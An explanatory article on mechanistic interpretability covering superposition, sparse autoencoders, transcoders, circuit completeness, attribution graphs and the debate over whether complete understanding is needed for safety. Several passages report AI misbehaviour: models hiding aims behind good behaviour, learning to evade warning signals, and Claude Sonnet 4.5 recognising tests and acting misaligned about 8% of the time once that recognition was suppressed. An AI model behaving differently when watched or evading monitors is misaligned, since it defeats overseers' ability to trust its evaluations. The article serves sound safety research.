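# From lists of features to complete accounts of circuits in language models

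## Features, circuits and the aim of listing everything a model represents

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output in terms of internal parts that a person can understand. Much of its recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training builds such a model by making many small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights. The finished model predicts text very well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and training doesn't produce a description of them.

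Researchers often produce that description in two steps. They first look for features, patterns in the model's internal activity that each stand for one property of the text, such as "this is French" or "this passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Then they look for circuits, the causal links through which features activate one another and produce an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use these terms in *Circuit Tracing* to describe their team's approach at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first step has produced lists of millions of features. It is less clear how far the second has got, and whether it is harder to finish than the first.

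### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

The usual design for such a model is the transformer. It starts by looking up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in the input. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer of the model reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. One full layer has two parts, and the equations that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give for them come to this in words:

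stream after attention = stream before + outputs of the attention heads

stream after the MLP = stream after attention + output of the MLP layer

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is exactly the sum of the starting vector and the earlier layers' outputs. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each earlier part contributed to a later result.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head gives every earlier position a weight and copies over a transformed version of the information there, scaled by that weight. The set of weights is called the attention pattern. In the text "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model makes its prediction at the last position, and only attention can bring the name "Bob" there from the first sentence.

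The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and works on each position separately. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model compares the final position's vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token to produce the logits.

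### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The obvious first step in interpreting a model is to study its individual neurons. This partly worked in image classifiers, where researchers found neurons that respond to curves or to dog snouts. Such clean cases seemed rare in language models. Most neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers could not tell which of those things was present just from knowing that a neuron was active.

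The leading explanation is superposition, an existing idea that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in *Toy Models of Superposition* using small networks for which they knew the true features. They trained a network to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With 20 features and room for 5, a network trained on features that were always active kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, at first by putting two features in exactly opposite directions.

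The opposite-directions trick stores two features *a* and *b* in the single number *h* = *a* − *b*. Applying ReLU to *h* gives back *a* whenever *b* is zero, and applying ReLU to −*h* gives back *b* whenever *a* is zero. The readout fails only when both are active. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on one input in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the variance a ReLU readout leaves unexplained in this case shrinks towards zero as the features get sparser. A purely linear readout always leaves at least half of the variance unexplained.

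Networks can also compute on features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to take the absolute value of each of 100 features. This takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network used its neurons for mixtures of features and approximated the absolute value of more than 20.

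Language seems well suited to superposition because much of the information a model stores rarely comes up. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's own authors. Such people presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens, so dedicating a neuron to each of them would be wasteful.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues explain that a network could keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions did not line up with the neurons. They therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which some decoder can still recover each feature. Two recent papers also challenge the premise that neurons are a poor unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron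 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features meant to replace them, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that many learned features closely match single neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions spread over many neurons, the task is to find the directions. The tool that made this practical is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to Pythia, a family of small open models built for research. They recorded the activation vectors *x* at one place in the model and trained the autoencoder to rebuild each of them as a weighted sum of directions *f* from a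 learned dictionary:

*x* ≈ *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + *c*₃*f*₃ + …

The dictionary usually holds more directions than *x* has numbers. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights *c*. The penalty drives most weights to zero, so only a few directions are active on any given token.

After this procedure, people or other language models name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from examples, then had a second model predict from the description alone where the feature would be active in other text. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with some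 activity on names), so labels vary a good deal in quality. On average, the features still scored higher than neurons.

The reconstruction is also imperfect. When the same researchers replaced the activations at one layer of their smallest model with the reconstructed ones, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 25 to 40.

A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, while a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. A sparse autoencoder therefore describes in readable terms what the residual stream contains at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the MLP layer's computation, so researchers can put it in the model in place of that layer.

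Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a feature that is active on Polish surnames. Suppose a researcher has sparse autoencoder features before and after an MLP layer and finds, on one prompt, that the surname feature helps activate a later feature. This influence passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and can change from prompt to prompt. A test on one prompt therefore can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname feature could be active on another prompt while the later feature stays off.

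With transcoders, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is the product of two numbers. The first is how active the earlier feature is on this prompt. The second is how well the direction the earlier feature writes to the residual stream matches the direction the later feature reads. This second number is fixed after training, so it is the same for every input.

This gain did not seem to make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder and judged each without knowing its source. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, though the sample was small and came from one layer of a model with 410 million parameters. Ameisen and colleagues later extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one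 layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used it to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt.

### What a circuit is

The word "circuit" in this sense comes from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced individual neurons and the connections between them. In one of their examples, an earlier layer has units that respond to wheels and units that respond to windows. Strong positive weights connect these to a unit in a later layer that responds to cars, becoming active when the parts occur together. The circuit consists of the part detectors, the car detector and the weights between them. Anyone can follow this circuit and test it by removing the wheel units, which should make the car unit respond less.

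The example works because each unit in it means one thing, so a reader can interpret a positive weight from "wheel" to "car" as a piece of reasoning. If a neuron responds to wheels, Korean text and legal citations, and it connects to another equally mixed neuron, the weight between them tells a reader almost nothing. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that weights usually make sense only when they connect understandable features, so circuit analysis in general needs a solution to superposition first. Researchers therefore hoped that once features gave them readable units in language models, they could go back to reading the connections, as they had in image models.

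Cunningham and colleagues gave an early example of this in a language model. They started with a feature in the last layer of a small model that raises the probability of a closing bracket. They switched off features in the previous layer one at a time to see which removals weakened it most, then did the same in earlier layers. This produced a small tree of labelled features that ended in the closing bracket.

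### Enumerative safety

Besides readable circuits, safety was another reason to want features, and it required finding all of them. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never engage in certain behaviors, such as deliberate deception and manipulation. Ordinary testing can't provide this because it covers only a sample of possible prompts. A model that behaves well on a million test prompts may behave badly on the next one, especially if that prompt is unlike the others. They proposed listing every feature in the model instead. A complete list would let researchers make claims about all of the model's features, which would be a large step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for, which they call "unknown unknowns".

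They wanted the list to help support claims such as that none of a model's features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits. In a footnote, they say that they are not quite looking for a model with no such features, since a model that represents the world has to represent the bad behaviour in it. For example, a model needs some notion of deceit to summarise a spy novel.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note by one of the same researchers, restated the aim of finding every feature. With a complete set, researchers could go through the features one by one and in some sense cover everything the model can do, including on inputs that no test contains. Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and said it had a significant chance of not working.

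Cunningham and colleagues use the name "enumerative safety" for an idea they credit to the 2022 paper and call an ambitious dream. Their version goes further than the original, aiming to explain the model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features and thereby guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, such as by deceiving. A sceptic's essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes the strategy most plainly, as going through all the features and checking whether each is safe.

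*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also describes how large the task could be. If every feature had its own neuron, counting the neurons would show when the list was complete. With superposition, it is not easy to know how many features there are to list. For a very large model, the search might start from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for at least a thousand times as many features as neurons.

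### How the inventories grew

The lists of features made in 2023 were small. Cunningham and colleagues worked with thousands of features, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted theirs from a one-layer transformer. Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a model that people used.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others respond to errors in code, to sarcasm, or to lying and power-seeking. For the last group, the researchers cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and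 actually lying are different things.

About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live ones. In the smallest dictionary, only about 2% were dead. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues also found a regular relationship between how common a concept is in text and how large a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it, and they stated that their set of features was incomplete.

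In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues reported cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later and smaller commercial model. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 34 million, because it covers the MLP computation of all layers together, while the earlier figure covers a single point halfway through a model.

Large dictionaries have since become available for models with public weights, including the Qwen-3 family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses Qwen-3 transcoders from 2025 that have 163,840 features in each layer.

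## Arguments: does a full list of features give you the circuits?

A list of features can be complete and still leave the circuits unknown. For example, a dictionary might have three features, A, B and C, that are always active together and equally strong in the data. In one network, A causes B and B causes C. In another, A causes both B and C, and B has no effect on C. A researcher would record the same activations on every token in both networks and write the same three labels.

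Switching B off distinguishes the networks because C stops activating in the chain but is unaffected in the fork. If C makes the model more likely to give dangerous advice, suppressing B removes that effect only in the chain.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose that a network computes C as a mixture of the other two features:

*C* = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*

The chain has *w* = 0, the fork has *w* = 1, and there is a possible network for every value in between. Since A and B are always equal in the data, C equals A in all of these networks, so observation can't determine *w*. Holding B at zero does reveal it, because C then becomes *wA*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) requires an explanation in this field to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. "The model has features A, B and C" is not a causal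 claim, while "B causes C" meets both conditions, because anyone can test it by switching B off and checking whether C changes.

Real features seldom overlap perfectly, so observation usually provides more evidence. If B is sometimes active without A, C's activity on those tokens is some evidence about whether B drives C, although a fourth feature could be responsible.

Activations can prove that a circuit has a middle step. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. A transcoder feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active if the sum passes a threshold. If a feature for "the answer is 5" read the two numbers directly, its sums for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as its sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems have the same numbers in the same positions. So if the feature were active on both problems whose answer is 5, it would also be active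 on at least one of the other two. A feature that is active only when the answer is 5 therefore needs an intermediate step, though the argument doesn't identify which features carry it out.

There are also far more possible links than features. The 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. At a million interventions a second, testing every pair once would take more than 28 years. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, which removes over half of the pairs, and most of the rest presumably never matter. Only about 235 of these features are active on an average token, and they form roughly 55,000 ordered pairs. But other tokens activate other features, so a map that holds for every token has to cover far more pairs.

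### What the vectors add

The best reply to this argument is that nobody has to test the pairs one by one. A transcoder feature comes with the vectors it reads and writes as well as a label, and from these researchers can calculate the fixed part of its direct influence on any later feature. For a cross-layer feature *s* and a later feature *t*, Ameisen and colleagues call this number the virtual weight:

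*V*(*s*, *t*) = (sum of the vectors *s* writes before *t* reads) · (the vector *t* reads)

The dot is an inner product, which measures how well the two directions match. A computer can calculate huge numbers of these weights without running the model on any text. In the three-feature example, the vector that C reads would match the one B writes if the features form a chain, and the one A writes if they form a fork.

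So the argument shows that a list of labels, even with activations, doesn't give you the circuits, but it doesn't rule out a list that includes the vectors. This exception is substantial, because anyone who trains a transcoder gets a set of direct links along with the features. The argument still applies to sparse autoencoders, which don't reproduce the model's computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) raise this as a general problem with feature dictionaries, arguing that they decompose activations but not mechanisms.

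Even with the vectors, much about the circuits remains unknown. Virtual weights cover only influence within one token position. When attention carries information between positions, the strength of the link depends on the attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt, so no single number describes it. Many large virtual weights also connect features that are never active together, which makes the raw weights hard to interpret.

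A deeper difficulty is that the weights belong to the transcoder. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP outputs, and several sets of links can do that. Ameisen and colleagues found a real case of the chain and the fork when they gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, the graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which started a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another. With a cross-layer transcoder, this chain disappeared, because features in an early layer can write directly to all the later ones. The researchers accept that the cross-layer version is mechanistically unfaithful if the original model does use such a chain.

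Both dictionaries described the same model on the same prompt, and both came with all their vectors. So we can tell from the vectors which links a dictionary contains, but we have to intervene on the model to learn which links the model uses.

### Four things that could be complete

"Complete" can describe at least four things. A complete inventory contains every feature the model has. A complete graph for one prompt contains every influence on the model's output, such as everything that leads it to predict "Bob" after "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". A complete circuit for a task contains everything the model uses across a family of such sentences with different names and places. A complete account of the model covers every input it could receive.

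Reaching one of these doesn't mean reaching the next. Attribution graphs, for example, contain only features that are active on the prompt. If the model has a backup mechanism that stays off while the main one works, a graph could account for the whole output and still omit the backup.

Going from single prompts to a whole task adds the assumption that the model handles all the task's examples in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average their scores over all the examples and return one circuit. These methods don't test the assumption. If the model handles half of the examples one way and the rest another way, the average blends the two.

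*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from single inputs instead. It extracts a circuit for each input from the top-scoring 1 to 30 per cent of components, then builds the task's circuit by consensus among them. This makes the choice of what to include explicit in the consensus threshold. A strict threshold leaves out mechanisms that only a few inputs need, while a loose one includes components that matter to hardly any inputs.

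The goal of enumerative safety is a complete account, or at least a large part of one, because a graph for one prompt or a circuit for one task does not cover other kinds of input.

### Completeness for a task

The best-known formal definition of completeness applies to tasks. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, finishes sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

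They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The whole model scored 3.56. To test the circuit alone, they knocked out every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The difference between circuit and model was 0.46, so the 26 heads kept 87% of the performance. The paper calls this property faithfulness. (The term "mechanistic faithfulness", used for attribution graphs, asks for more, namely the same steps as well as the same output.)

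Wang and colleagues then knocked out all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the score fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers added the eight strongest of these to the circuit as "backup name movers".

A circuit can therefore match the model's output and still be missing part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model *M* that has two identical paths, *C*₁ and *C*₂, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who has found only *C*₁ will see perfect performance. Their completeness criterion is meant to catch the omission. If *F* is the score and *C* \ *K* means the circuit with the parts in *K* knocked out, then for every subset *K* of *C* this gap should be small:

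|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

In the example, let success score 1 and failure 0, and let *K* be all of *C*₁. Knocking *K* out of the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, while knocking it out of the model leaves *C*₂, which scores 1. This is the largest possible gap, so *C*₁ is incomplete.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test every one, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. With random subsets, and with whole groups such as the name movers, the gaps were small and the circuit looked complete. They then built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap most. Some of these subsets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score, and most of them mixed heads from different groups in ways that made no obvious sense.

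A smaller circuit without any backup heads shows the weakness of output matching even more clearly. It matched the model's output to within 0.1, closer than the full circuit did, yet random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. The adversarial search, which was the hardest test, found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so adding the backup heads had helped mainly on the ordinary tests.

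The criterion also has flaws. Niels and Iván, who analysed it on a research training programme, note that when *K* is empty the gap is just the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit automatically counts as incomplete. Suppose that one component does the whole task, and two others always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. A circuit with the useful component and only the −1 fails the test. Removing the −1 makes it complete, although an incomplete circuit ought to need something added. They also consider it debatable whether a circuit should have to contain every backup. Perhaps it shouldn't if the aim is to explain an ordinary output, but it clearly should if the aim is to predict what happens after someone suppresses a component.

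Some researchers use "completeness" for a simpler test, in which they remove the circuit and check that the model can no longer do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied this test to 75 circuits in Pythia models. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to 0.44% for the other six. The test is close to Wang and colleagues' criterion with *K* set only to the whole circuit. It shows that nothing outside the circuit can fully replace it, but not that the circuit and the model respond alike when only part of the circuit is removed.

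Recent results suggest that redundancy varies a lot between tasks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) returned to the GPT-2 small name circuit and searched for backup heads without using the known list. Adding the top eight to a circuit that lacked backups cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24 on that paper's measure, so about half remained. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. Wang and colleagues' formula would count that excess as a gap too, since it takes the absolute difference.

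*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern for the concept of being alive. The researchers deleted the circuit they had found, ran the same search on what was left, and recovered almost nothing in any of four models. They caution that the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections, but a compact second circuit of the kind in GPT-2 small seems unlikely in these models.

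### How a search can miss a backup path

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why automatic searches often leave backups out. They sort the connections into a component B by how B's inputs combine. In an AND gate, B needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

Searches usually start from a normal run of the model and corrupt one connection at a time, replacing its activity with activity from an altered prompt. If the output barely changes, they discard the connection. Researchers can also work the other way round, starting from a run on the altered prompt and restoring one connection at a time. For a gate with two inputs, the two procedures give these results:

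| Gate | Normal run, one input corrupted | Altered run, one input restored |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B switches off | B stays off |
| OR | B stays on | B switches on |
| ADDER | B weakens | B partly recovers |

Suppose B is an OR gate with active inputs A₁ and A₂, and a search corrupts the connections in turn. When it corrupts A₁, B stays on because A₂ still drives it, so the search discards A₁. When it then corrupts A₂ as well, B switches off, so the search keeps A₂. The finished circuit reproduces the output exactly but lacks one of the model's two paths. If the search had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁ instead. A faster type of search, which estimates the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, finds neither.

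Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output has all the connections of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. They also prove that the smallest circuit whose removal makes the task fail has all the connections of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that passes one of these tests therefore has a reason to leave out part of the mechanism.

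They propose running both procedures and comparing the results. Connections that only corruption finds belong to AND gates, those that only restoration finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three existing search methods. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing standard circuits with the same number of connections, and the combined circuits varied less between random seeds. In the name task, the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates tended to join different functions.

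The combined circuits reproduced the output only about as well as the standard ones. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes their advantage hard to demonstrate, and describe the contribution as mainly theoretical. The method could also miss the kind of backup that Niels and Iván describe, which the main component suppresses until that component fails. In an OR gate, by contrast, both paths are always active. While the backup is inactive, corrupting it has no effect, and neither does copying its inactive state into an altered run. Finding it requires disabling the main path first and then looking again, as Wang and colleagues did.

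### Does safety need completeness?

Researchers disagree about whether the most ambitious of these targets is worth pursuing for the sake of safety. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that people will understand the inner workings of AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes a fuller case for its goal, to "fully understand how neural networks work". The essay compares testing a model from outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information and can mislead. Using a debugger often exposes assumptions that the programmer didn't know they were making. Understanding should matter most where two explanations predict the same behaviour, as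 when a model might be behaving well only to hide other aims. The essay also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working on future systems.

The same essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and that the strongest available metrics "give a score of precisely zero" for every existing technique. The author takes this as a reason to value rigour, since a field with unsaturated metrics can measure its progress, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that full understanding is close.

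One commenter called full human understanding "an unattainable goal", because a model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. The weaker goal of being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, runs into the same problem, because a fully reliable answer has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change it. The commenter had once hoped for good arguments short of proof, but had grown less optimistic because of self-repair, in which disabling one mechanism can bring out another, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. An explanation that was accurate before an intervention may therefore be wrong after it.

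Another commenter defended the ambition by arguing that weaker methods can achieve less, even at their best. If developers optimise a model against a warning signal, they may teach it to avoid the signal rather than the behaviour. Deeper understanding would let them fix the cause, and might be harder for the model to evade. A mathematician in the same discussion asked whether researchers could have a valid explanation for every small region of the data but none that covers all the regions together. They would then have a complete set of task circuits without a complete account of the model.

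*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, is the leading statement of the pragmatic position. In it, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach", and that the field's practical successes came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". It now prefers problems with a measurable test and recommends trying the simplest method first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter about guarantees in remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*: "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough".

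The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activity that tracked this recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need a full list of features or a full circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

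This is strong evidence that partial understanding can uncover a problem, but much weaker evidence that it can show there are no problems left, because other behaviours may depend on directions that nobody has looked for. Much of the disagreement is about which of these safety requires. Managing risk with many imperfect checks doesn't require a complete account, but ruling out a whole class of dangerous circuit requires something much closer to one.

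Critics of the pragmatic turn mostly worry about what it will do to research. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that asking how each project will be useful "steers people away from making important scientific contributions", since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related complaint that if interpretability has to beat methods that take less effort on a task score, the work that survives is whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understood more. The DeepMind team had already partly answered this by pointing out that a test can measure understanding, as when some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team also wants more people to move to pragmatic work, but does not claim that ambitious work should stop.

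AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the aim of understanding models mechanistically: "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety." It compares models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules, and argues that a file of several terabytes is unlikely to reduce to an explanation a person can grasp. It also notes that in 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The article instead recommends working from the top down, by finding and adjusting broad patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as honesty.

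*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing. Its examples include better model designs that grew out of the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in text. These benefits came from partial findings, so they don't show that a complete account is possible. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, challenge the sceptics on what safety needs. They also draw on the life sciences, but they conclude that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece fails to provide. They want an account of the system's functional organisation, which might leave out a great deal of detail.

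The sceptics seem right about compression. A short explanation of a huge model will lose rare cases, and AI Frontiers notes that these are often the dangerous ones. But a broad pattern for honesty is also a short description, and it can miss the same cases.

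## How an attribution graph is built and what its error nodes contain

An attribution graph uses labelled features to describe how a model produced its next token on one prompt. Researchers had drawn similar graphs before. Dunefsky and colleagues traced transcoder features on single prompts, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders to make most of a model's computation strictly linear. Ameisen and colleagues added features that write to several layers, a different pruning method, and error nodes, which represent what the features do not reproduce.

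### Training the features

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer of the original model. Let *x*(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and *y*(ℓ) the output of the MLP there. The encoder calculates how active each feature is:

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

Each row of the matrix *E*(ℓ) is the vector that one feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. The decoder then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features at that layer and at all earlier ones:

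*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

The columns of *D*(1→ℓ) are the vectors that the features of layer 1 write to the output of layer ℓ. A feature therefore has a separate vector for every layer from its own to the last. A per-layer transcoder has only the final term of this sum.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖²

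sparsity loss = λ × sum over features of tanh(*c* · ‖*d*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ consists of the vectors that feature *i* writes to the different layers, joined end to end, and the researchers choose λ and *c*. Multiplying by the length of *d*ᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by making activations tiny and the written vectors long. The function tanh starts at zero and flattens out near one, so doubling its input from 2 to 4 raises its output only from 0.96 to just under 1. For strongly active features, the penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of them.

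If activating a feature would reduce the reconstruction loss by less than it adds to the sparsity loss, training favours leaving the feature off. Some error is therefore part of the design, and a larger dictionary would not remove all of it. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%.

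Training takes a lot of compute, though outside groups can do it for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, 5 million features would take over 3,800 hours.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

Once they have the features, researchers can run the model with *ŷ*(ℓ) in place of every MLP output. This replacement model is much more readable than the original but only roughly approximates it. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time. Errors build up from layer to layer because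 later features are computed from a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have distorted, and the CLT wasn't trained on such streams.

A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original can't explain why the original gave its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the stream to control its scale before a layer reads it). They then replace the MLPs with features, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add back whatever part of the MLP outputs the features missed at each layer and position.

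On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

### Why each feature's input is an exact sum

The graph describes this local model and has four types of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt. Each feature node stands for one feature at one position where it is active. Error nodes hold what the features missed, and output nodes stand for candidate next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for drawing these graphs. The library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

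An edge from a source feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the virtual weight between the two in the local model. If both features are at the same position, *w* includes the fixed number *V*(*s*, *t*) from the previous section. It also includes every route through attention heads, each scaled by the recorded attention pattern. Embedding and error nodes have no separate activation, so the weights of their edges depend only on how well their vectors, once carried to the target, match what the target reads.

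The total input to a feature, before JumpReLU, is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

*h*(*t*) = sum over all sources *s* of *A*(*s*→*t*)

The stream that *t* reads is the sum of the starting vector, the earlier MLP outputs and the earlier attention outputs. In the local model, each MLP output is a sum of vectors written by active features, plus an error vector. No MLP neurons remain between one feature and the next, so the path between them has no neuron nonlinearity.

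Attention would normally make the sum invalid, because changing one source can change how much weight a head gives to each position. When the attention pattern is frozen, a head only multiplies the stream at each earlier position by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight, then adds the results. Doubling a source's vector therefore doubles what the head passes on from it. The same holds for two heads in a row, so every route from a source to *t* multiplies the source by a constant.

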